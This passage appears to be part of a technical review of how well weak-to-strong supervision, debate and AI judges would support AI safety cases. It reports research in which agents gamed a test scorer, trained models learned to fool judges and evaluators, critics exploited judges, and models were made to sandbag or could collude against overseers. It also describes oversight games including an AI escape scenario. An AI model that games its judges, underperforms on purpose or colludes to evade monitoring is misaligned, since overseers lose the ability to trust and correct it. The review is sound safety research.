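A developer can test a larger model or a new task directly. When nobody can check the answers, all the evidence is indirect.

### From small models to Claude Sonnet 4

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues at Anthropic tested both a change of task and a change of model. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had searched for better ways to train a strong model (Qwen3-4B-Base, four billion parameters) on the labels of a weak one (Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, half a billion parameters). The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods by hand and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

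The researchers then applied two of the agents' leading methods to mathematics and code. They could adjust the settings but not redesign the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the hand-tuned result. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on predictions the strong model made before any training, which were much poorer on code. A developer can check the quality of those predictions before reusing the method on a new task.

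A third method had reached 0.78 on the small models. It estimates how likely each weak label is to be right, partly from which reply the strong model prefers, and then trains on corrected labels. The researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training infrastructure and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. Their best configuration raised the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

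Wen and colleagues suspect an elicitation failure, meaning that they failed to draw out what the model knew. They had the model choose between replies A and B in a single token, without reasoning first, and the resulting preferences were too weak to correct the labels. They think a richer way of asking might work but have not tried one. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't help a safety case much, because a developer who can't draw out a model's knowledge, for whatever reason, has a poorly supervised system.

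The trial changed the model, the data and the infrastructure at once, so it can't show that the model's size was the problem. It also gives no information about the method that reached 0.97. Anthropic's summary says the researchers tried the agents' most effective method on Sonnet 4, but the full report identifies the method they tried as the one that reached 0.78.

The 0.97 is probably too high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use for tuning. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model from different random starting points, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Agents also discovered correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Capping submissions stopped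 these tricks only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it disqualified the cheating it detected, but even without cheating, agents with unlimited scoring will favour methods that happen to suit those particular questions.

Researchers usually guard against this by including test questions from a different source, but that was not enough here. One agent found that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the weak teacher. Methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and code datasets also did well on the separate test questions, presumably because those questions contained the same patterns.

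Wen and colleagues therefore advise testing the final method on entirely new datasets. The mathematics and code results nearly meet this standard, because the agents had developed the two methods on chat data. A safety case should cite those results, including the failure on code, rather than the 0.97 figure.

### A production model and a measured safety gap

Chen and colleagues reported a much better result on a production-grade model in August 2026. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This early version was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap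 between the early version's safety score and a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

The scores come from Petri, an open-source auditing tool. One AI model invents scenarios that might provoke misbehaviour and talks to the model under test, and an AI judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. In their main experiments on smaller models, Chen and colleagues kept Petri as an independent test. With Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 optimised the Petri score, which was also the result they reported. The 65% is good evidence that an AI agent can raise this score on a production-grade model, but nobody knows how much of the improvement would appear on a different test.

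The winning solution was also the best of more than 50, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, as Chen and colleagues note about their results on smaller models. The released model's 72% probably has less of this bias. If so, the real difference is more than seven points.

A combined score for ten kinds of misbehaviour can also hide wide variation. In a similar run on an open model with 32 billion parameters, the combined score was 22%, but gains ranged from 9% for helping with harmful activities to 54% for sexual content.

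For a safety case about oversight, the main problem is that the experiment did not test weak-to-strong supervision. Sonnet 5 proposed the training data, but the audit measured which data worked, so the result did not depend on Sonnet 5's own judgement of a stronger model's behaviour. The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of what models can do. A developer could cite the result to argue that a model can help fix known problems in its successor if there is a trusted way to measure them, but the result does not show whether a weak judge can supervise a much stronger model.

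The experiments on smaller models are better evidence of transfer. For each of the ten failures, AI agents developed methods to improve the scores of a model with two to seven billion parameters on three to five benchmarks. In all ten cases, the best method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

This success depended on using several benchmarks. One team of agents worked with a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the data a model processes. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and left the gap 12% wider than before training on the other. Three teams each optimised for a single jailbreak benchmark, and on average their methods made almost no difference on the others.

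Higher benchmark scores did not always lead to better audit results, either. For prompt injection, a mid-ranked method cut the Petri score (lower is safer) from 8.7 to 2.5, and the top-ranked method cut it to 2.1. For deception, a mid-ranked method cut the untrained model's score from 7.5 to 5.4, while the top-ranked method cut it to 5.7. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, so the pattern is uncertain, but developers still have reason not to assume that every benchmark gain makes a model safer elsewhere.

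The researchers did not test whether the gains last after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could matter if a developer keeps training the model. In its summary of the August study, Anthropic adds that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. The paper has also appeared under a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which fits the evidence better than the original claim that automated researchers can do this "reliably".

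### Extrapolating to more capable models

A developer may need to argue about models more capable than any that researchers have tested. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate from trends how well oversight would work on them. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to prevent misbehaviour, and a usually stronger Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Each model gets a separate Elo rating for each role, like a chess player's. If the ratings are G and H, the Guard's chance of winning is

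1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. A lead of 200 points gives it 76%, and a lead of 400 gives it 91%.

The researchers then compared these game ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected the game rating to stay flat while models are too weak to play, then rise in a straight line as general ability increases, then go flat again when more ability no longer helps.

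They studied four games. In Debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides malicious behaviour in a program and the Guard inspects it. Mafia is a party game in which five villagers try to identify one secret enemy. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a company, and another plays the monitor trying to stop it.

In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. This is encouraging because it suggests a good judge might cope with very persuasive debaters. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more from extra ability than Guards did, mainly because more capable models wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

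Engels and colleagues analyse nested oversight for large gaps in ability. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose a Guard has a 400-point lead in the game over a Houdini of the same general ability, and loses one point of that lead for each point by which the Houdini is more capable. Against a Houdini 400 points more capable, the Guard has no lead and wins 50% of the time. Adding an intermediate model halfway between them creates two steps, and the Guard in each step has a 200-point lead. The chance of winning is 76% at each step and 58% for both. With three equal steps, the chance of winning all of them falls to 56%, because the extra chance to fail outweighs the benefit of a smaller gap at each step.

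The researchers used the trends from the four games to calculate the highest achievable success rate when the final Houdini is 400 points more capable than the first Guard.

| Game | Estimated success of nested oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other three games mostly because of how it is scored. A judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time, whereas random players almost never win the others.

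All four estimates assume that the straight lines continue beyond the data. The models in the experiments had Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, so no two were 400 points apart. The calculation also assumes that neither role reaches the upper flat part of the curve. But in the researchers' own practice game, a counting game with a perfect strategy, ratings levelled off once models found that strategy. The true success rate would be lower than the estimate if Guards levelled off first in real oversight, and higher if Houdinis did.

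Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the steps are independent. The product is too high if a Guard's undetected mistakes weaken the next Guard, and too low if success at one step makes success at the next more likely. The calculation also assumes that a model becomes a trustworthy Guard once it has undergone oversight. The researchers instructed their models to deceive, and a model that became deceptive through training might behave differently.

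The slopes are uncertain. Judges improved with general ability on three of the four sets of debate questions but hardly at all on the fourth, and each set had only 20 questions.

Engels and colleagues call their work a first small step. They finished most of the experiments in April 2025, and much more capable models have come out since, so researchers could now check whether the newer models fall on the fitted lines. A correct prediction would be far better evidence than the original fit. Until then, the figures are more useful as a warning than as support for a safety claim, since even the highest is close to 50%.

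### Small models in place of people

Weak-to-strong experiments also substitute a small model for human supervisors. Burns and colleagues identified two disanalogies that could make the results look too good.

Burns and colleagues call the first difference imitation saliency. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. If developers train such a model on human labels, it may learn to predict the labels, including the mistakes, instead of using its own better knowledge. The student models in the experiments had no comparable practice at imitating small models. This could matter a great deal, because performance gap recovered (PGR) fell almost to zero when the researchers made the weak labels very easy to copy. That was an artificial extreme, and nobody knows how close a real model trained on human labels would come to it.

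The other disanalogy is pretraining leakage. The students' pretraining data already included text by people who could do the tasks well, such as answers to science questions in online forums. Knowledge that no human has may not appear in any text and could be harder to elicit. The researchers' image recognition test is somewhat reassuring, because its students had not been trained on any classification labels before the experiment and still outperformed the weak supervisor.

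Burns and colleagues proposed checking the substitution directly, for example by having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest models and seeing whether the results look similar. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a similar experiment with adults. The task was to read two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and say which one the man had written. Five people were only 60% accurate. A language model reached 80% with a method that uses no human labels, which matched its accuracy with correct labels. The model did worse when it was given the five people's labels as examples.

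People were actually weaker than the model on this task, and their labels failed to bring out what the model could do. But only 53.8% of the 48 example labels were correct, compared with 50% for guessing, so the labels contained very little information. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with supervisors who are fairly good but make consistent mistakes.

A small model and a human supervisor with equal accuracy may know different things, and so may help the same student model by different amounts. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student that is right 60% of the time could learn from a teacher that is right 70% of the time and end up at 75%. It proposes that this happens because each knows things the other doesn't. *Accuracy Is Not Value* shows mathematically that even complete information about how several supervisors' errors overlap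 leaves a range of possible error rates for the student. A developer who plans to use human supervisors therefore needs some experiments with human labels, even if the small model in its other experiments is as accurate as those supervisors.

### When nobody can check the answers

When people can't check a model's answers on hard tasks, one approach is to train it on easier tasks that people can label correctly and hope that what it learns carries over. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that this did not work consistently, and that models did best when the training and test questions were close in difficulty. If that holds more widely, success on moderately hard questions is weak evidence about performance on much harder ones.

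Relying on weak labels for the hard questions is also risky. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites earlier evidence that confidently wrong labels can destabilise the student's training entirely when the data differ from the supervisor's usual data.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built tests that have known answers but reproduce difficulties they expect on tasks that people can't check. They tested methods that learn from easy labelled tasks and methods that use no labels. They did not test weak-to-strong training, though some of its techniques work similarly to the methods they tested.

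One difficulty is that some other feature of the text may be more prominent in the model than truth. When the researchers added a note that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. They also tested whether the methods could identify which public political statements were factually correct, but almost every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

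The examples that matter may also be rare. A developer who wants to detect malicious computer commands will mostly have safe ones to learn from. Canavan and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one, where guessing would give 50%. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only one method exceeded 75%. That method was trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and it reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% with an eight-billion-parameter one. These results show that transfer between very different tasks is possible, but success with one model doesn't guarantee it with another.

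The third difficulty concerns questions with no definite answer, where a good method would express less confidence. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with statements of political values, and the methods assigned about as much confidence to the political statements as to the mathematics. If an overseer did the same with open-ended research questions, reviewers could not tell from its confidence which verdicts to distrust.

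Combining several methods helped in some cases but did not reliably overcome any of the difficulties. Canavan and colleagues conclude that standard benchmarks probably make such methods look better than they are. They warn that on a real task without known answers, a method's failure could stay hidden until it caused a catastrophe. Bowkis and colleagues have the same concern about automated alignment research. If researchers find no way to align a model, they know they have failed, but if their solution contains an undetected error, they will deploy the model with false confidence.

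A developer can reduce this risk by taking checkable tasks that resemble the intended use, adding misleading cues, rare dangers and unanswerable questions, and confirming that the oversight method still works. Passing would rule out the problems the developer had thought of, but Canavan and colleagues caution that real tasks could present others, and that their own tests share this limitation.

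## Whether the gains survive a model that optimises against its judge

An oversight method can work on a new model and a new task but still fail once a developer uses its verdicts to train the model. Training rewards whatever the judge approves, so the model may learn to win approval without being correct. This is called judge hacking, and it is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task as intended.

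### Average error and worst-case error

A judge's error rate on a fixed set of questions is an average over the kinds of mistake in that set. If wrong answers come in several kinds, the share of them that the judge accepts is

p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + p₃m₃ + …,

where each p is the share of wrong answers that are of one kind, and each m is the judge's miss rate for that kind. A fixed test measures this sum for one set of shares. If the judge stays the same during training, so do its miss rates, but the shares change, because wrong answers earn a reward only when the judge accepts them.

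Suppose a judge accepts 1% of ordinary mistakes and every mistake of one rare kind, which makes up 1% of all mistakes. It accepts about 2% of mistakes overall. If training raises the rare kind to half of all mistakes, the same judge accepts 50.5% of all mistakes. The only upper limit that holds under any training is the judge's highest acceptance rate for any kind of mistake the model can learn to make, which is 100% here. An ordinary test set provides little information about that limit because it contains very few of the rare mistakes that determine it.

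A debater's record of wins doesn't limit its mistakes either. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives an example in which both debaters try to minimise their worst possible losses. The proposer has a one-in-four chance of starting with a wrong answer and wrong supporting evidence that together never incur a loss, so it has no reason to change and makes a mistake in every round. Mistakes are rare in the same example if the debaters instead minimise regret, which is how much worse they do than the best strategy in hindsight.

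### How far the error rate moved

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, directly measured how many wrong answers a judge accepts as a model trains against it. Wang trained two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The reward came from a fixed judge that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of right answers at the start of training.

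The table gives the results for the 0.5B model, which solved 33% of a separate set of test problems before this training. "Late" means steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Model's test accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen, 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Llama, 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
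| OLMo, 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

A safety case that relied on the 7B Qwen judge's first figure would imply that the judge approves 16 of every 100 wrong answers, but the judge would approve 47 of every 100 from the trained model. The 3B judge did much worse. On the test problems, its approval rate rose from 57% to 91% while the model's accuracy fell to 25%, so at least 66 of every 100 answers were wrong but approved.

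The accepted answers were mostly fluent, ordinary-looking solutions with a mistake. One that the 7B judge accepted was correct until the end, where it gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

Wang also repeated the training, this time rewarding correct answers. The 1.5B model gained 5.4 percentage points in accuracy, so its failure to improve under the judges was due to their rewards. The 0.5B model showed no clear gain even with this reward. Its flat accuracy under the 7B judge may therefore be due more to the model or the short training than to the judge, though the judge still accepted far more of its wrong answers.

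The experiment used very small models on one easy task, and the judges gave one-word verdicts without reasoning first, so the 47% is not a reliable estimate for a leading AI system. But the experiment does show that an error rate measured before training can be too low by a factor of three, even when the judge has several times as many parameters as the model it supervises.

### Better scores on fixed tests

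Choosing a judge that scores better on a fixed test doesn't reliably help. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied judges with an easier job, which was to decide whether a model's answer matched a correct answer they were given. Extra training on labelled examples raised one judge's recall, the share of right answers it recognised, from 49% to 62%, and also made its approvals more reliable. But when this improved judge was used to train a model, the rewards rose sharply after about 450 steps while true performance fell. Training with the original judge showed no such problem and produced a better model, with a best average score of 57.3% against 55.6%.

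One type of judge that gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning stayed accurate throughout a similar training run. The design of a judge can matter more than its test score, at least on this task.

Using several judges may not be enough. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on their own verdicts about their answers. The approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families often made the same mistakes, and a strict panel from three families still accepted 55% of the errors. Wang found less overlap, with a Llama judge accepting almost none of the errors that fooled the weakest Qwen judge. Zhou kept false approvals at zero by having the judge commit to its own answer first, but that requires a judge that can solve the problem, and scalable oversight is meant for problems the judge can't solve.

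Judge hacking is harder to detect on tasks with no correct answer to check against. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow general instructions and used a much larger model as the "gold-standard" evaluator. On a fixed test of agreement with this evaluator, two of their judges scored 88 and 89, where 100 is perfect agreement. The first judge didn't reason before scoring, and models trained with it soon began to get lower scores from the evaluator. Using larger judges of this kind only delayed the decline.

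Models trained with the second judge, which did reason, earned very high scores from the evaluator. When the researchers read the answers, they found that an eight-billion-parameter model had learned to deceive the evaluator as well as the judge. Rewriting the evaluator's instructions didn't stop it. Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful model in place of ground truth when they extend their experiments to fuzzy tasks. Given Liu and colleagues' result, that model's judgements would need a good deal of human checking.

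### Adding a critic during training

The study that reported the 45% performance gap recovered (PGR) is also the best test so far of whether debate reduces judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a solver, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. The solver started out slightly worse than the judge at these problems but soon overtook it, as a new AI system might overtake the older one supervising it.

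In the baseline condition, the judge read the solver's answer and voted eight times on whether it was right, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate condition, a critic argued against the answer before the judge voted, and the critic's reward was the share of votes against the solver. One model learned both roles. A third condition let the solver reply to the critic, and a fourth rewarded correct answers directly, to show what was achievable. In the other three conditions, the researchers used correct answers only to measure the results.

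They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and FP count the right and wrong answers the judge accepted, and TN and FN the wrong and right answers it rejected. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge who guesses scores about 0.

In the baseline, rewards kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the solver's accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy peaked about two points higher and stayed near its peak. The sustained accuracy is more useful than the higher peak. A developer with no correct answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that requires stopping at that moment is of little use.

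Some of this stability may have come from slower training, since the debate runs used a learning rate a quarter of the baseline's and only half of each batch went to improving the solver. Slower learning alone could delay judge hacking, though it less obviously explains the higher peak. The comparison also rests on three baseline runs and four debate runs. MCC doesn't show how many wrong answers the judge accepted, the figure a safety case would need if the judge also reviewed work after deployment.

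Debate helped more when the judge was weaker. The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge's MCC held up best when the solver could reply to the critic, next best with the critic alone, and worst with no critic. With the reply, the weakened judge produced a solver nearly as accurate as the one the normal judge produced with one round of criticism. The reply gave no advantage with the normal judge.

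### The critic as a source of hacking

The debate result depended on a limit of between 50 and 150 words on the critic. In early experiments without one, the critic wrote at length and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues add in a commentary on the paper that the solver's accuracy collapsed. They think judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training unless something restrains the players. But a short limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake, and people may most need help with subtle mistakes.

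The limit didn't make the critic honest. In most runs, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions but rewarded when the judge rejected a solution. By late in training, it rarely conceded that a solution was correct.

A separate test relied on the same tendency of rewards to override instructions. The researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but training brought it back to about the usual peak, with and without a critic. They call this "a relatively mild stress test". A model can easily learn to ignore a sentence in its instructions, so the recovery is weak evidence that more training would remove a misleading habit acquired through earlier training. When they also told the critic to mislead a weakened judge, the solver still recovered, but the critic kept misleading the judge.

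The paper compares its results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also used debate and a weaker judge to train a model on mathematics. Solution accuracy rose there too, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge during training. It learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

Kenton and colleagues point to differences in setup. The model in the study by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of its easier problems, which Kenton and colleagues think is why its reasoning was restricted to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. Kenton and colleagues started with a solver and critic that both had a lot left to learn, used more capable models, and updated all of the models' parameters. These explanations are reasonable, but nobody has tested them one at a time to see which matter. The results also conflict less than they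 appear to, because the DeepMind critic dominated the judge too before the researchers limited its length.

How much a hacked judge matters depends on what the developer uses it for. In the DeepMind proposal, the critic and judge only provide the training signal, and users see only the solver's first answer. The solver's accuracy is therefore what matters, and training with a judge that rejects many correct answers may still produce an accurate solver. If the judge also approves work after deployment, the share of the trained model's wrong answers that the judge accepts matters too.

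Kenton and colleagues list other limits. They scored only final answers, so a solution with faulty reasoning could count as correct. They don't know which kinds of hacking debate prevents, or why accuracy levelled off below what training on correct answers achieved. A critic rewarded for leading the judge to the true verdict improved only slowly, although a critic trained to classify the solutions itself learned reasonably well. The judge and the solver were similar models, and a person supervising a far more capable system might fail in other ways.

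### Selecting answers instead of training

Full training runs are expensive, so researchers would like a cheaper way to test whether a judge stays reliable when a model optimises against it. In a 2026 study by Gould and colleagues, the research group Arcadia Alignment tried best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one the judge rates highest. Like training, this favours answers that the judge rates highly, but it leaves the model unchanged.

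Suppose there is a pool of N answers, and an answer's rank r is N if the judge likes it best and 1 if it likes it least. If the researchers draw n times from the pool and can draw the same answer twice, the chance that they end up with the answer of rank r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 answers, each has a 2% chance of being selected in a single draw, but with ten draws the judge's favourite has an 18% chance. The researchers can vary the pressure on each side separately by applying the same formula to critiques, favouring those that count most against the solution.

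The study used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater, weaker open models as judges and 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, choosing the answers the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, so judge hacking occurred without any training. Adding a critic reversed the fall. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. Selecting the strongest critiques instead of using ordinary ones made almost no difference on average, although the data were too noisy to rule out a small benefit.

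That last result is hard to reconcile with the DeepMind study, where early experiments with an untrained critic did no better than the baseline. The study concluded that the critic must learn alongside the solver. A difference in optimisation strength could explain the disagreement, because training can discover new answers, while best-of-n only chooses among those the model already gives.

Best-of-n also treats each question separately, so it can't detect a trick that works on all of them. Kenton and colleagues have some evidence that such tricks transfer easily between questions. The gap in reward between training problems and unseen ones was much smaller when the reward came from a judge than when it was based on correct answers. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to the question.

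Arcadia Alignment says a good result from its method is necessary but not sufficient for training to work. A developer could therefore use the method to reject a judge that fails under mild pressure. The method is cheap only compared with training a leading model, since generating the debates cost about $500 per question.

### Judge quality or the capability gap

We could better predict how a judge will perform under optimisation if we knew whether reward hacking depends on the judge's own ability or on the gap between its ability and the model's. If it depends on the gap, a developer could keep supervision safe by limiting how much ability increases between generations of models. Kenton and colleagues describe reward hacking as worse when the judge is weaker than the model. But weakening their judge lowered its ability and changed the gap at the same time, so their experiment can't separate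 the two effects.

Wang tried to separate them by pairing different judges and models. The measure of judge quality was AUC, the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. If A is the judge's AUC and a is the model's accuracy, the gap is

ln(A / (1 − A)) − ln(a / (1 − a)).

The 3B judge had an AUC of 0.844 on the 0.5B model's answers, and that model's accuracy was 0.33, which gives a gap of 2.40. The 7B judge and the 1.5B model had a gap of 1.49. A judge reaches the halfway point when the share of wrong answers it accepts has risen halfway from its starting level to 100%. The 3B judge reached it 3.5 times sooner than the 7B judge despite the larger gap, so the gap alone does not determine the outcome.

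Across all 12 pairings, judges with a higher AUC ended up less badly hacked, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between the gap and how badly the judge was hacked was −0.30 (−0.80 to 0.34). These results favour judge quality as the explanation, but Wang couldn't formally separate it from the gap because there were so few pairings and many shared a judge or a model. For the speed of hacking, neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

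The data barely cover the case that matters most for oversight, in which the judge is weaker than the model. Only one judge was smaller than the model it supervised, and it came from a different model generation and could solve about as many problems as the model. Its results showed no sign of an effect from the gap between judge and model, but the comparison judge was already accepting nearly every wrong answer, so the smaller judge had little room to do worse.

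AUC also does not work well enough to certify a judge. Wang tested whether measurements taken before training could predict the outcome for three new judges. AUC put all three in the right order, but a random guess would do that one time in six. Huang and colleagues' improved judge did better on the fixed test but worse in training, which suggests that the pattern may not extend to judges with special training. In debate, the critic further complicates the prediction. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that a judge's raw capability did not predict whether it would benefit from a critic.

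### Models that hold back or deceive

In all these experiments, hacking came from ordinary trial and error and required no plan to deceive. The model produced varied answers, the judge approved some of the wrong ones, and training made those more common. A model that pursued its own aims could behave well throughout the test and mislead the judge later, or it could hold back during training. A stable judge score doesn't rule out either possibility, so it can't replace the exploration guarantee that the debate-based safety argument needs.

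There is a little direct evidence on models that deliberately underperform. Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) made small models underperform on chosen topics. Training then restored their performance more slowly with weaker judges in one experiment and with longer debates in another. Longer debates slowed recovery mainly because progress on other topics no longer carried over to the chosen ones. The models were poor at hiding what they were doing.

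Debate also depends on both sides trying to win. Kenton and colleagues accept that models that are already misaligned could easily cooperate to fool the judge. They propose starting debate training before a model becomes misaligned, so that models never gain by cooperating. A developer who relies on this needs separate evidence that the model was not already deceptive when debate training began, and none of these studies provides it.

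### What a robustness result licenses

A good robustness result lets a developer claim that a particular judge, under particular rules, stayed accurate while a particular model trained against it for a stated number of steps on a stated kind of task. This is much stronger than a score on fixed answers, because it measures the judge on the answers that training produced. But it may not hold for a longer run. One of Wang's Llama judges was still getting worse after step 150, and a developer who stopped measuring there would have missed the rest of the decline.

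A result from one training run may not hold in a second. Wang trained the 0.5B model against the 7B judge four times with the same settings. In one run the judge passed the halfway point at step 119. In the other three it never did, although one lasted 250 steps. A developer should therefore measure the judge during the training run that produces the deployed model, and treat earlier runs as evidence about what to expect.

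To measure how the judge's accuracy changes during training, the developer needs tasks with known answers that were not used in training, and should report the share of wrong answers the judge accepts at several points up to the end. If training continues during deployment, as it does in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, so must the measurements. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. If they are right, a judge will not stay accurate indefinitely, and the safety case should state the error rate at which the developer will stop training.

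These checks are possible in mathematics and programming. On tasks where nobody knows the right answer, a developer would have to mix in checkable tasks and assume that the judge fails at about the same rate on both kinds. That assumption is doubtful because Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to have much more trouble telling a persuasive argument from a sound one when there is no definite answer.

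## How much statistical confidence the results give

Even if a developer measures the right judge on the right tasks, the result comes from a limited sample. A few hundred questions are often enough to tell whether an oversight method beats a baseline, but showing that errors are as rare as a safety case requires may take thousands, or more than anyone could mark.

### Beating a baseline and staying below a limit

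Researchers usually report a significance test, which measures how easily chance could have produced the difference they observed. A safety case needs an assurance bound, which is the highest error rate still plausible given the data, at a stated confidence level.

Suppose a judge misses 100 of 500 wrong answers without help, and 50 of another 500 after reading a critic's comments. If the critic had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance about once in 100,000 experiments, so the critic almost certainly helps. But the judge's miss rate with the critic could still be as high as 12.5%, at 95% confidence. If the safety case allows a miss rate of at most 1%, the same result is strong evidence that the method is not good enough.

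The main finding in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* was statistically significant, but 39 of the 92 participants still chose wrongly. Even if their answers were independent, the true error rate could be as high as 51%. Recruiting more participants would make this estimate more precise but would not lower the true error rate.

### The zero-failure bound

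A test of a given size gives the lowest bound when it finds no errors at all. If each trial has the same probability p of an error, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p, the developer needs enough trials that a system with an error rate of p would pass at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

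The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. The number of trials is therefore roughly 3/p.

| Limit on the error rate | Trials for 95% confidence, no errors | Trials for 99% confidence, no errors | Trials for 95% confidence, one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 47,437 |

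Even if all 507 human judgements in the debate study by Carro and colleagues had been correct and independent, they would have shown only that the error rate was below about 0.6%. When the claim is about how many errors a judge misses, only wrong answers count as trials, so a set of 500 answers that is half wrong provides 250 trials.

A method's true error rate has to be well below the limit for the method to have a good chance of passing. If the rate is half the limit, the method will get through a test at 95% confidence without an error only 22% of the time. If it is a tenth of the limit, the method will pass 74% of the time.

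The calculation also assumes that the test cases are like those in actual use and that the answer key is perfect, as *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) points out. If the people who wrote the key made the same mistake as the judge, the test will record a missed error as a success, and running more trials will not fix this.

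### Why testing alone can't show very low rates

Safety engineers encountered these numbers long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, engineers would wait over a million years to see a failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

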